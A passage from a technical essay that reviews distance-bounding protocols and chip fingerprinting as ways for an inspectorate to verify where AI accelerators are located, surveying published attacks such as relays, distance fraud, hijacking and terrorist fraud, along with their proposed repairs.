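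The proposed repair has the two devices compare their estimates of each other's clocks. If one finds the other's clock slow, the other should find the first one's clock fast by the same amount. An attacker could fake both estimates, but he would have to guess about half of the unpredictable bits in each message. The repair therefore depends on how many wrong bits the receivers accept. With 4,096 bits per message, his chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, if the error limit is 22%, but one in four if the limit is 25%.

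The comparison wouldn't stop Mix-Down in single-sided ranging, because the attacker can shift the frequency of both messages without losing any distance. In the slides for *Time for Change*, Anliker (2023) sees "no silver bullet in sight" and says the new version seems to use single-sided ranging by default.

It is unclear whether the IEEE will adopt a repair. Luo (2024), in *Clock attack to SS-TWR in the case of UWB MMS*, showed the standard's task group another clock attack on single-sided ranging, and said that double-sided ranging was necessary but also needed more study. Powell (2026), in *WG15 SA Ballot Results (4ab, 4ac, 4ae, 6a)*, reported that a draft won 80% approval in a ballot that closed in March 2026, with 386 comments unresolved. IEEE SA (2026), the institute's standards body, did not include 802.15.4ab among the standards it approved between June and September. IEEE's *P802.15.4ab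 PAR extension*, a request for more time, gave December 2026 as the expected date for submitting the standard for final review.

### The clock on a server board

Mix-Down gains metres from a frequency error of a few parts per million because the reply time is long. An error that small would not matter in a 20-nanosecond exchange between accelerators. But the ultra-wideband attacker works from outside, and the receiver rejects a signal if its frequency is too far off. The owner of a server board can change the clock itself, so they could introduce a larger error.

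On a typical server board, a crystal or clock-generator chip outside the processors supplies a reference frequency. A circuit inside each processor, called a phase-locked loop, multiplies that frequency to the speed the processor needs. The owner could replace the outside part, and the loop would follow the new frequency over some range. The processor can't reject every deviation, because some are normal. For example, PCI Express allows a board to lower its 100-megahertz reference by up to 0.5% in a slow, repeating pattern that reduces radio interference. Over a 1,610-nanosecond round trip, a 0.5% change in frequency changes the measured distance by 1.2 metres. The inspectorate would need the manufacturer to document which reference the timer uses and how far the processor would follow a false one.

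The inspectorate could also check the clock remotely by asking the measuring chip for a signed tick count twice, an hour apart, and comparing the difference with its own clock. Even if network delays varied by a few milliseconds, this would measure the chip's average clock speed to about one part in a million. But the owner could run the clock correctly for most of the hour and slow it only during the test, which may last less than a millisecond.

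An oscillator inside the measuring chip would make that harder. The chip could time the replies with it, or use it to check that the outside clock hadn't changed speed during the test. Oscillators built entirely on a chip generally keep worse time than quartz crystals, and their speed changes with temperature and voltage, but they may be accurate enough if the round trip is short. An oscillator that was off by 5% would cause a distance error of about 1.3 centimetres over a 1.7-nanosecond round trip, compared with 7.5 metres over a microsecond.

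Temperature and voltage sensors could reduce the remaining error in both the reply circuit and the oscillator. Each chip could run the test only within a set temperature and voltage range and include its readings in the signed result. The verifier would then base the time limit on the fastest reply and the slowest oscillator possible within that range. The manufacturer would have to measure reply time and oscillator speed across the whole range, and the sensors would have to sit close to both circuits, because one part of a large chip can be much hotter than another. A narrower range would allow a tighter time limit but reject more honest chips. For example, an accelerator that had just finished a heavy job might have to cool down before taking the test.

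## Can the answering chip lie about its own distance?

On a short link, changing an honest chip's clock or temperature shifts the measured distance by only centimetres or metres. An owner who has taken over the answering chip's firmware, or copied its keys into another device, can attempt distance fraud without an accomplice by sending the reply before the challenge arrives. If the guessed reply is correct, the chip or device can appear close from any distance.

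Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, give the example of an ankle bracelet that confines someone to their home. The wearer could go out if the bracelet still appeared to the monitoring system to be in the house. How much the wearer can do depends on their access to the device. In the paper's black-box model, the cheat cannot observe or change what happens inside the device. In its white-box model, the cheat controls the device completely.

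If an accelerator still runs its original firmware and its keys have not leaked, the owner is limited to the black-box model. The chip replies only when it receives a challenge, so the owner can only send it guessed challenges early, as a man in the middle would. Sending a reply without a challenge requires white-box control.

### Guessing the challenge

In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the correct replies to a 0 and to a 1 always differ, so a chip that replies early is right half the time. Its chance of passing n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ.

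Hancke and Kuhn's protocol gives a dishonest chip better odds. At about half the positions, the two tables of replies hold the same bit, and there the challenge doesn't matter. At the other positions the chip has to guess. Its chance in each round is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

A dishonest chip's chance of success happens to equal that of a man in the middle who questions an honest chip early. A signed list of challenges helps against the man in the middle but not against a dishonest chip, which can reply early, wait for the real challenges to arrive, and then sign an accurate list of them. Even with a signature, the test still needs 155 rounds to keep the chance of distance fraud below 2⁻⁶⁴.

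The figure of 3/4 is an average. For a particular pair of tables that differ at d positions, the chance of passing is

P(chip passes) = (1/2)ᵈ

Hancke and Kuhn's eight-round example used the tables 10011011 and 01110110, which agree only in rounds 4 and 7. A dishonest chip would have to guess the challenges in the other six rounds, so its chance of success would be one in 64, or 1.6%. The average over all possible tables is 10%.

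In the design by Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues, replies also depend on earlier challenges, which lowers a cheating chip's chance of passing a long test if it has to guess every challenge. But Avoine and colleagues point out in their framework that a device just outside the distance limit may receive the earlier challenges in time to use them. Suppose two accelerators are a metre apart and a new round starts every 100 nanoseconds. Each challenge reaches the answering chip after a few nanoseconds, long before the next round, so the chip has to guess only the current challenge and its chance of success in each round goes back up to 3/4.

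A dishonest chip must also time its guess so that the reply arrives after the challenge has left but before the time limit. Fixed gaps between rounds make this easy. The measuring chip could vary the gaps at random and reject any run in which a reply comes too soon. If the time limit were 2 nanoseconds and the gap varied over a range of 100 nanoseconds, a guessed reply would arrive at the right moment only about once in 50 attempts. Replies would have to be short pulses, because otherwise a dishonest chip could hold the wire at one voltage until the measuring chip read it.

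On noisy links, distance fraud can determine how long the test must be. In *Challenges in Distance-Bounding*, Boureanu and Vaudenay calculate the number of rounds needed by SKI, a protocol that Boureanu helped to design and prove secure. They assume that noise spoils 5% of rounds and that the test may reject 1% of honest devices. To keep an attacker's chance of success to about one in a million, SKI needs 91 rounds against a man in the middle but 151 against distance fraud.

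### Searching for a favourable nonce

A dishonest answering chip can improve its odds before the timed phase begins. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the measuring chip sends its nonce first. The answering chip can then calculate the tables that many different nonces of its own would produce, and send the nonce whose tables differ at the fewest positions.

In 2010, Avoine and colleagues estimated that a single PC could try about eight million nonces a second. In a 20-round test, one second would almost certainly be enough to find a nonce that makes the tables identical, and the chip would then pass every time.

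Longer tests are harder to cheat, but an accelerator can also search through nonces faster. If it tried a billion nonces before a 155-round test, the best one would typically give tables that differ at about 40 positions. That would raise its chance of passing from about 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. Bringing the chance back down to about 2⁻⁶⁴ would take about 220 rounds.

Reversing the order of the nonces stops this search, because the answering chip must send its nonce before it receives the measuring chip's. It could still abandon a run when the resulting tables are unfavorable and start another, but each attempt would require a new exchange of messages.

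### A keyed function with a back door

The tables come from a pseudorandom function. Several security proofs for distance-bounding protocols replaced this function with a truly random one and then calculated the probability that a cheat succeeds. In 2012, Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay showed in *On the Pseudorandom Function Assumption in (Secure) Distance-Bounding Protocols* that this replacement is invalid for distance fraud, because a dishonest answering chip holds the key and a pseudorandom function is only guaranteed to look random to someone who doesn't.

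To prove the point, they built a function with a back door. Let K be the shared key, A the answering chip's nonce, M the measuring chip's nonce, g a sound pseudorandom function, and v any fixed string of n bits. The new function f is

f(K, A, M) = v followed by v, if A = K

f(K, A, M) = g(K, A, M), otherwise

An outsider can distinguish f from g only by submitting the key K as a nonce, and a sound g makes K infeasible to work out. So f still meets the definition. But a dishonest chip can set its nonce equal to K, which makes both tables equal to v. It then knows every reply in advance and always passes.

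Boureanu and colleagues found attacks of this type on five protocols, including Hancke and Kuhn's. With other specially built functions, an outsider could extract the long-term key from an honest device in three protocols that mix that key into their replies. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol doesn't do this, and Boureanu and colleagues list no such attack on it.

They concede their examples may seem contrived. Boureanu and Vaudenay add that the attacks may be impractical with ordinary functions, although nobody has proved this. For accelerators, the risk depends on who chose the function. A widely studied public standard is unlikely to contain a back door that helps the owner, but a secret design from a chip maker with close ties to the owner would deserve less trust.

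Boureanu and colleagues propose masking, a repair that combines the function's output with a random string. In one version that Boureanu and Vaudenay describe, the verifying side picks the table contents at random, hides them with the function's output and sends the result. The answering device computes the same output and uses it to recover the tables. A dishonest chip then cannot influence their contents, so neither a back door nor a search for nonces helps it. Its chance of passing each round is still 3/4, because random tables agree at about half their positions.

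The measuring chip knows both tables, so before each 155-round test it could also count the positions where they differ and start again with new tables if there were fewer than 64. This would discard only about 1% of honestly generated pairs of tables. A dishonest chip's chance of guessing every challenge would then be at most 2⁻⁶⁴, whatever function the protocol used and however many runs the dishonest chip abandoned.

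### Taking credit for a neighbour's replies

Distance hijacking spares the dishonest chip from guessing, because an honest device nearby answers the challenges. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, named this type of attack in 2012 and showed how it defeats Brands and Chaum's protocol:

1. An honest neighbour of the measuring chip commits to its secret bits. The measuring chip takes the commitment to be from the distant chip.
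2. The neighbour answers every timed challenge correctly and quickly.
3. The neighbour reveals its secret bits and signs the transcript. The distant chip intercepts this message, signs the same transcript with its own key, and sends that instead.
4. The measuring chip finds that the commitment, replies, times and signature are all valid. It concludes that the distant chip is nearby.

The attack works because only the final signature shows which chips took part, and the distant chip can replace it. The measuring chip does not time the signature, so the replacement does not have to arrive quickly.

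The neighbour follows the protocol and doesn't know that it is helping. Cremers and colleagues imagine a thief with an employee's stolen smartcard, sitting in a van outside a secure building. The building's computer accepts only cards that prove they are inside. The thief has no accomplice there, but can use the card of another employee who suspects nothing. Some protocols discourage accomplices by making a cheat reveal its long-term key to whoever helps it. That would not deter this thief, who has no reason to protect a stolen key.

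Cremers and colleagues examined 19 protocols and found attacks on ten. The ten included all three versions of Brands and Chaum's protocol that they tested, the method that lets two devices time each other, and that method's noise-tolerant successor. They found no such attack on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol or its close descendants when every device ran the same protocol. In those designs, the replies come from a key that the measuring device shares with one particular partner, so a nearby device with a different key would give the right reply only about half the time.

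### Tying the replies to one chip

Three apparent repairs to Brands and Chaum's protocol fail. Adding the answering device's identity to the signed message is not enough, because the distant chip writes its own signed message and can put its own identity there. An earlier analysis had concluded that this repair would be enough.

Encrypting and authenticating the messages before and after the timed phase also fails to stop the attack. The distant chip opens one secure channel to the neighbour, posing as a device measuring the neighbour's distance, and another to the measuring chip, as the device under test. It receives the neighbour's commitment through the first channel and forwards it through the second. The timed bits travel outside both channels because there is no time to encrypt them, so the neighbour answers the measuring chip's challenges directly. Afterwards, the neighbour sends its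 secret bits and signature to the distant chip, which re-signs the transcript as its own.

The remaining idea is to XOR each reply with a bit of the answering chip's identity. But two chips from the same production batch may have similar serial numbers. If their identities differ in three bits, the neighbour's replies are already correct for the distant chip in all but three rounds. The distant chip only has to overpower the neighbour's signal in those three rounds and guess the right bits, so it succeeds one time in eight.

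Cremers and colleagues give two repairs that work. In the first, the chip hashes its identity together with a secret nonce and uses the output as the secret bits in the timed phase. Even a small difference in identity then changes about half the replies, so the neighbour's answers are useless to the distant chip. The chip calculates the hash beforehand, so its replies take no longer.

The other repair leaves the timed bits unchanged but includes the chip's identity in the commitment. The distant chip can't reuse the neighbour's commitment, which names the neighbour, and it can't make its own because the neighbour's secret bits stay hidden until the timed phase ends.

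The proof for this second repair assumes that the measuring chip can't receive its own challenges as replies. A circuit board's owner can easily break that assumption. If a dishonest chip commits to secret bits that are all 0, every correct reply is the same as its challenge. The owner can then connect the measuring chip's outgoing wire to its incoming one, and the challenges come straight back and pass as correct replies from a chip that may be in another country. Hashing the identity stops this loop, because the dishonest chip can't choose a hash output that is all zeros. A device that flipped the right bits on the way could still succeed, but it would be the dishonest chip's accomplice.

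### Honest neighbours in a server rack

A rack may contain dozens of identical accelerators, so an owner could exploit the measuring chip's many honest neighbours. Suppose the inspectorate asks chip A to show that chip C is within ten centimetres. C is in another city, but honest chip B is five centimetres from A. The owner connects A's timed wire to B and routes the slower messages through C. Under Brands and Chaum's original protocol, A would sign a proximity proof for C, even though A and B both followed it.

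Assigning each measuring chip a single permitted partner doesn't prevent this. Cremers and colleagues show that a measuring device can accept replies that a neighbour produced for its own partner. If several measuring chips combine their results to map the rack, the owner can use a different neighbour for each one. The distant chip may then appear at a position where there is no chip.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would be safer in a rack, but only if the chips set up their session keys carefully. In the usual public-key method, each chip sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret. C could pass A's public value to B, and B's to A, while signing both as its own. A and B would then compute the same key, and each would treat it as a key shared with C. If C also passed on their nonces, B would compute the same tables that A had computed for C, and could answer in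 C's place. To prevent this, each chip can include its own identity and its supposed partner's in the input to the function that makes the tables. A would then use the identities of A and C, while B would use those of B and C, so their tables would differ.

A second protocol on the same hardware can bring the danger back. Cremers and colleagues describe a variant of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol in which the measuring device supplies the table contents, which might suit a cheap tag with a poor random number generator. The variant is safe when used alone. But a distant cheat could run the original protocol with the measuring device, pose as a measuring device itself, and use the variant to load the resulting tables into an honest neighbour. The neighbour would then answer every challenge correctly. The two protocols must have compatible timing circuits, but they need not share any long-term keys.

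A debugging mode that lets someone choose the reply bits would have the same effect, and every accelerator of the same design would have it. The manufacturer could permanently disable such modes before shipping, or reserve the timing circuit for one protocol. Cremers and colleagues also suggest placing decoy devices near the measuring device to catch a cheat that tries to use them. The inspectorate would struggle to do that, because the owner decides what goes into the rack.

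| Attack | Chip the owner must take over |
|---|---|
| Relaying messages, fitting a faster wire or altering the board's clock | None |
| Questioning the answering chip early | None |
| Replying before the challenge arrives | The answering chip |
| Searching for a good nonce or using a back door in the keyed function | The answering chip |
| Distance hijacking | The distant chip, but not the neighbour or the measuring chip |

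Hardware design could make a firmware takeover less useful. A fixed circuit could generate the nonces, keep the tables where firmware can't read them, and reply only when a challenge arrives. It could also sign a transcript only if its own timing circuit had exchanged the bits in it. To cheat, the owner would then need the chip's secret key, which would let another device answer without these restrictions.

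## What if the owner lends out a chip's secrets?

An owner can cheat in a single run of the test using only the chip's replies for that run, without its long-term key. Suppose the declared answering chip is in another city, and the owner has installed a small device beside an honest measuring chip. The distant chip computes its replies in advance and sends them to the device, which then answers the challenges locally.

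This attack is called terrorist fraud. As Avoine and colleagues define it, a dishonest prover outside the permitted distance actively helps an accomplice pass the current test without giving the accomplice any advantage in later attempts to pass as that prover. The last condition separates terrorist fraud from handing over the key, which no protocol can prevent.

*Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) gives the example of a confidential laboratory whose door opens for authorised researchers' phones. A researcher who is far away helps a friend at the door get in. She is willing to help him once but won't give him her private key, which would let him come back whenever he liked.

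Hancke and Kuhn's protocol has no defence against this:

1. The measuring chip and the distant chip exchange nonces, and the device beside the measuring chip passes them on. Nobody is timing this stage.
2. The distant chip computes both tables of replies and sends them to the device. For a 155-round test, that is only 310 bits.
3. The timed phase begins. The device looks up each reply and passes every time.
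4. If the protocol also requires a signed list of challenges, the device forwards the list and the distant chip signs it.

Afterwards, the device holds 310 bits that it can't use again, because the next run has new nonces and therefore new tables. The pseudorandom function prevents anyone from recovering the key from the old tables. Brands and Chaum's protocol fails in much the same way, because the distant chip can hand over its secret bits before the timed phase and sign the transcript after it.

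### Tables that reveal the key

The standard countermeasure is to build the two tables so that anyone who has both can calculate the long-term key. Jason Reid and colleagues published a simple version in 2007. *Reid et al.'s distance bounding protocol and mafia fraud attacks* (2010) describes it as the first protocol to resist both relay attacks and terrorist fraud using only a shared secret key. Table 0 comes from a keyed function of the two nonces and the two devices' identities. Table 1 is table 0 XORed with the long-term key.

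In Hancke and Kuhn's eight-round example, the tables were 10011011 and 01110110. If they had come from Reid's protocol, the key would have been 11101101.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Table 0 | 10011011 |
| Table 1 | 01110110 |
| Table 0 XOR table 1 (the key) | 11101101 |

An honest run reveals only one bit at each position, which leaks nothing about the key. But a distant chip that gives its accomplice both tables also gives away the key. If it gives only one bit at each position, the accomplice does no better than a man-in-the-middle attacker who queried the chip early, with a 3/4 chance of answering correctly in each round.

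Some researchers had put that chance at 7/8, which would have meant 333 rounds instead of 155. Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2009), in *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, trace one version of this claim to the belief that a new nonce changes only a quarter of the bits in a table, when it changes about half.

Reid's tables also affect distance fraud. They differ wherever the key has a 1, whatever the nonces are, so a dishonest chip gains nothing by searching for a favourable nonce. But a chip whose key contains few 1s could cheat easily on every run. The manufacturer would have to issue only keys in which at least 64 bits are 1 to keep the chance of distance fraud below 2⁻⁶⁴.

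In Reid's protocol, the measuring chip has to know the answering chip's long-term key. Bussard and Bagga's earlier design avoids this by using public-key cryptography. The answering chip has a private key x, and everyone knows the matching public key. The protocol works as follows:

1. The answering chip picks two random numbers, u and k, and calculates e = ux − k, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number. It publishes u.
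2. It sends a separate commitment to every bit of k and every bit of e.
3. In each timed round, it replies with the next bit of k if the challenge is 0, or the next bit of e if the challenge is 1.
4. It opens the commitments to the bits it has revealed, and the measuring chip checks them.
5. It gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the measuring chip that k and e really do come from x without revealing anything else about x.

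Anyone who has all of k and e can add them to get ux, and then work out x. The protocol needs one round for each bit of the large number. At 2,048 bits, the timed phase would take about 0.2 milliseconds with 100-nanosecond rounds, and the commitments would total about a megabyte. Peris-Lopez and colleagues consider such a protocol useless for cheap radio tags, but two accelerators could run it easily.

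### Attacks on the countermeasure

Key-revealing tables put an honest chip's key at greater risk, because an attacker who obtains both bits at any position learns one bit of the key.

Chong Hee Kim and colleagues showed how to do this to a later protocol of the same type, by Yu-Ju Tu and Selwyn Piramuthu. The attacker flips one challenge on its way to an honest device and lets the reply through unchanged. With tables like Reid's, the flip makes the device reply from the wrong table. If the verifier still accepts the reply, the two tables must agree at that position, so the key bit is 0; if it rejects the reply, the key bit is 1. By repeating this at every position, the attacker could recover a 155-bit key in 155 runs. Avoine and colleagues list Reid's protocol among those also broken by key recovery.

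Kim and colleagues' own design, the Swiss-Knife protocol of 2008, adds a final message in which the answering device authenticates the challenges it received. This message exposes a flipped challenge and reduces a man-in-the-middle attacker's chance of success to 1/2 per round.

Peris-Lopez and colleagues showed how to extract the key from the Swiss-Knife protocol just by listening. The protocol's tables depend on the long-term key, a constant and the tag's nonce, so they repeat when the nonce does. Wherever the challenges in two runs with the same nonce differ, the eavesdropper has seen the bits from both tables and can XOR them to get a key bit. Each repeated nonce reveals about half of the key bits still missing.

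How soon this happens depends on the length of the nonce. Peris-Lopez and colleagues assumed that cheap tags would use short nonces, perhaps 16 or 32 bits long. With 32 bits, the first repeat comes after about 82,000 runs on average. Two accelerators could run the timed phases of that many 155-round tests in 1.3 seconds. With 128-bit nonces, the timed phases up to the first repeat would take them about 11 million years.

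Peris-Lopez and colleagues proposed a replacement called Hitomi. Avoine and colleagues say it has a milder form of the same flaw, and other researchers have since found weaknesses that expose its key. There is also a key-recovery attack on Bussard and Bagga's protocol.

Longer nonces prevent accidental repeats, but an accelerator's owner can experiment on it indefinitely. If the owner found a way to make the chip's random number generator repeat, they could learn the long-term key from key-revealing tables without opening the chip. Under Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the same fault would expose only the tables for the repeated runs.

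### Giving away only part of the key

A distant chip can also hand over all but a few bits of its tables. Suppose it withholds one of the two bits at each of ten positions. The accomplice has a 3/4 chance of answering correctly at each of these positions, so it passes about 6% of the time. The accomplice can then find the ten missing key bits by trying all 1,024 combinations against a recorded run. If the chip withholds 64 key bits, searching for them is impractical, but the accomplice passes only about once in 100 million attempts.

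*Distance-bounding for RFID* (2012) found that tolerating wrong bits to allow for noise significantly weakens this type of defence, because a dishonest device may be able to help an accomplice and still keep its key secret.

In a 440-round test that accepts up to 60 wrong replies, the distant chip can withhold one bit at each of 200 positions. Its accomplice then makes about 50 mistakes on average and passes roughly 95% of the time, but still lacks 200 bits of the key. On a quiet link between two chips, the measuring chip could allow just one wrong reply in 155 rounds. If the distant chip hid 64 key bits, its accomplice would pass about once in four million attempts.

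Researchers disagree about how to define the accomplice's "advantage" formally. Avoine and colleagues describe some definitions based on whether the accomplice does better in later attempts, and another based on whether someone could reconstruct the key from what everyone near the verifier learned over several successful runs. One early definition doesn't allow the distant device and its accomplice to communicate during the timed phase, which Avoine and colleagues consider less realistic. Debant, Delaune and Wiedling show in *Symbolic Analysis of Terrorist Fraud Resistance* that the distant device has a best strategy in their formal model under mild conditions, so a search for attacks can focus on that strategy.

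### An owner with nothing to lose

These protocols deter terrorist fraud but don't make it impossible. Bussard and Bagga assume that the private key is so valuable that its holder won't reveal it to anyone. That is reasonable for the researcher and her friend, who have different interests, but not for a company that owns both the distant accelerator and the device beside the measuring chip, because it loses nothing by copying the key from one to the other.

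Making the key more valuable wouldn't do much to deter the company from lending it out. Even if the key also gave access to the company's bank account, the company could trust its own device with it. The deterrent might work if the company needed help from someone else, such as an engineer at a rented data centre, but the inspectorate couldn't count on that.

Key-revealing tables could make the problem worse. An owner who managed to read the ordinary Hancke-Kuhn tables for one run could cheat in that run. With Reid's tables, the owner would also get the long-term key and could cheat in every later run. For accelerators, it seems better to use ordinary tables and build hardware that won't release them.

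*Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* studies this arrangement. It adds a third party to the usual prover and verifier by modeling a piece of hardware that the prover holds but can't tamper with. If the hardware releases nothing except its replies, a dishonest holder has no secrets to lend and is limited to the attacks open to an outsider, such as relaying messages or querying the hardware early.

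In an accelerator, that hardware would have to protect the session key as well as the tables and the long-term key. If ordinary firmware negotiated the session key and loaded it into the timing circuit, an owner who had replaced the firmware could copy that key to the accomplice. The accomplice could then compute the tables, even though the long-term key had never left the chip.

How well this works depends on how well the hardware resists physical attacks. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing feature to withstand advanced physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported using physical access to extract attestation keys from commercial server processors.

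A small device holding a chip's extracted key can sit beside the measuring chip and answer every challenge on its own. The test still gives a correct upper limit on the distance to the device that replies, but that device is no longer the chip whose location the test was meant to check.

### Identifying a chip by its imperfections

A fingerprint based on small manufacturing differences, like the one Tee and Happel propose, does not depend on a stored key, so copying the key would no longer be enough.

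The method makes a GPU's processing cores race to increase a shared counter. The number each core reads shows its place in the order, which varies from one GPU to another. A random seed chooses which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer or regulator would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a trusted server would send one of those seeds, compare the result with the record, and never use that seed again.

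They rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

This is good evidence that the fingerprints differ between GPUs, but the task was to find the closest match among 24 known GPUs. The experiment didn't test forged fingerprints from an attacker. Tee and Happel say that further work must test more GPUs and check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. An attacker must also be unable to simulate the GPU well enough to predict its answers.

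Recording the fingerprints for a supply of 1,000 single-use seeds would take about six and a half hours per GPU, at 2.9 seconds a run and eight runs per seed.

Alpay and Alpay use the pattern of memory delays across a GPU's cores. They compared one RTX 5090 (170 cores) with one RTX PRO 6000 (188 cores). After adjusting the delays so that only their pattern mattered, they checked, for each of the 358 cores, whether the most similar other core came from the same GPU. It always did.

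But these were two different products, with different core counts and cache sizes. The experiment shows that the method can tell the two models apart, so it would catch a provider that substituted a different model, but not that it can distinguish one RTX 5090 from another. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on other researchers' work for the stronger claim.

### Does a fingerprint close the relay gap?

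Alpay and Alpay combine their fingerprint with a location check based on network delays. They recognise that the location check alone can be fooled, because a GPU in a forbidden country could forward challenges to a compliant machine elsewhere, which would reply in time. They write that "the fingerprint closes that gap", since the other machine can't reproduce the enrolled GPU's pattern of delays.

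That would be true if the timed reply contained the fingerprint, but in their experiments the two measurements were separate. For the B200's location, 169 internet probes timed connections to an open port on the host computer, which can answer without involving the GPU. A separate program on the GPU measured the memory delays, and the certificate then combined the results using hashes. A hash can be used to check that nobody has changed the data since, but not that both measurements came from the same place.

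An owner could therefore put an ordinary computer in the permitted country to answer the probes, run the fingerprint program on the real GPU elsewhere, and put both genuine measurements in one certificate.

The owner could also reuse an old fingerprint. In the six-hour test on the RTX 5090, every later snapshot of the pattern correlated with the first at more than 0.999. This stability makes the pattern useful for identification, but a recording from yesterday would also match today. The published formula for the certificate includes no fresh random number from the verifier, and the owner controls the computer that reports the results. The owner could therefore submit a recording with a little noise added, without running the program.

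Tee and Happel's method avoids some of these problems. Its single-use seeds make old recordings useless, and the server times the fingerprint itself, so the GPU that produces it has to be close enough to respond in time. But producing the fingerprint takes seconds, so an owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 4,350 kilometres of distance. Tee and Happel mention both overclocking and better-optimised code as ways to do this.

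A 10-centimetre limit allows two thirds of a nanosecond for the signal's round trip, so the verifier would have to know the running time of a 2.5-second fingerprint to within about one part in four billion. The verifier can't know it that precisely when the owner controls the board's clock and temperature.

Taking the fingerprint slowly and then running a fast distance-bounding test with a key would not prove that the accelerator is close, because the verifier couldn't tell whether the same device did both. The fingerprint would come from the real accelerator, wherever it was, but the timed replies could come from a nearby device with the copied key.

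This is one case of a more general limit. In *Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties*, Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini (2013) studied whether a verifier could use signal strength and noise instead of a clock. They concluded that no protocol without time measurement can resist terrorist fraud, even when the attacker has limited computing power, because a well-placed accomplice can relay everything in both directions. A fingerprint collected separately from the timed exchange has the same weakness.

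They found one way around this, which is to send random data too fast for the accomplice to capture all of it and pass it on. Accelerators have very fast links, but a board's owner could extend the wires, which would still carry all the data.

### A fingerprint in the wiring

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes a much faster fingerprint for processors made of several small dies, called chiplets, in one package. The chiplets sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon that contains the wiring between them. InterPUF sends signals along two routes of nominally equal length and records which arrives first. The order depends on tiny manufacturing differences. A controller on the interposer repeats this on many pairs of routes, discards unreliable results and hashes the rest into a 256-bit digest.

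One race takes six clock cycles, or about 2 nanoseconds at 3 gigahertz. Even if a distance test counted all of that as slack, it would allow only 30 centimetres of extra distance. The controller then checks each chiplet's identity through a joint computation that keeps both sides' secrets hidden, which takes much longer, at 5 to 30 microseconds.

| Fingerprint | Tested on | Result | Time needed | Distance light could cover, out and back |
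|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing cores (Tee and Happel) | 24 H200s | 98.8% identified from one run, 100% from two | 2.9 s | 435,000 km |
| Memory delays (Alpay and Alpay) | Two GPUs of different models | 100% of cores matched to the right GPU | About 2.5 s on a B200 | 375,000 km |
| Racing signals in a package (InterPUF) | Five simulated chips | 98.2% of bits the same when repeated | 2 ns for one race, up to 30 microseconds for the full check | 30 cm to 4.5 km |

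Tashdid and colleagues have tested InterPUF only in simulations and circuit-design software, and have not yet built it, even on a reconfigurable chip. They trained a machine-learning model on 8,000 challenges and responses, and it predicted new responses no better than chance. But the design scrambles the challenges and hides the raw results of the races, so this test gives little evidence about security against an owner who could probe the wiring directly. InterPUF also requires interposers with reconfigurable routes, which are still mostly a research topic.

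InterPUF's most useful feature for a proximity proof may be its check for altered wiring. Each stage of a route has a slower and a faster setting. The controller races two routes with every stage on the slower setting, then switches stages of the losing route to the faster setting until that route wins consistently. The number of stages switched shows how far behind the route was. Untouched routes should give similar numbers, so a route with a hidden detour would stand out.

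This compares two wires directly, so slowing a clock would not hide a longer wire. An owner who lengthened both wires by the same amount might still go undetected, but that would be difficult inside a finished package.

Two large accelerators usually have separate packages, with an ordinary circuit board between them, so InterPUF could not check the link that the inspectorate cares about. It would suit a guarantee processor built into the same package as its accelerator. Even there, the controller turns the races into a fixed digest and uses it as a secret in every later check, so an owner who managed to read the digest could copy it like any other key.

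## What if the owner controls both chips?

The defences so far depend on the measuring chip to report its times honestly. In a card payment, the shop's terminal does the timing, and Drimer and Murdoch warn in *Keep your enemies close* that someone may have tampered with it. If a customer disputes a payment, the records may show that the card passed the distance test, but a third party can rule out a relay only by trusting the terminal's round-trip time. Drimer and Murdoch say the merchant's bank is responsible for insisting on tamper-resistant terminals. The inspectorate is worse off, because the company under suspicion owns the chip that does the timing.

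### A shop that helps the relay

A shop has little reason to stop a relayed payment, because it gets the money either way. In 2016 Mastercard added a relay check to its contactless specifications. The shop's reader sends the card a random number and times the reply. The customer's bank receives no proof that the reader did this, so a rigged reader can skip the check and accept a payment from a distant card. Tom Chothia, Ioana Boureanu and Liqun Chen named this fraud collusive relaying in 2019.

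They also proposed a defence called PayBCR, which puts a TPM security chip in the reader to sign the times. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues (2020), in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, describe how it works:

1. The reader sends the TPM a random number. The TPM adds the current time, t₁, and signs both.
2. The reader sends the card a shortened copy of that signature.
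3. The card immediately replies with a random number of its own and a time limit.
4. The reader passes the card's number to the TPM, which adds the new time, t₂, and signs both.
5. The card signs a record of the payment that includes its random number, its time limit and the shortened signature.
6. The bank checks the signatures, and accepts the payment only if t₂ − t₁ is within the card's time limit.

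The reader can't give the card the first signature before the TPM has produced it, and it can't get the second signature before the card has revealed its random number. The trip to the card and back must therefore fit between t₁ and t₂. A dishonest reader can lengthen that interval but can't shorten it, unless it guesses the shortened signature and sends the guess to the card early. The shortened signature has 32 bits, so a guess succeeds about once in four billion attempts. Accelerators could use the whole signature to make guessing even harder.

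Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues implemented PayBCR using an ordinary contactless reader, a test card from Mastercard and a laptop with a TPM. They also implemented Mastercard's protocol, which no shop was using at the time. For each protocol, they wrote a dishonest version of the reader that skipped the timing check, then relayed payments through it. The software standing in for the bank accepted the relayed payments under Mastercard's protocol and rejected them under PayBCR.

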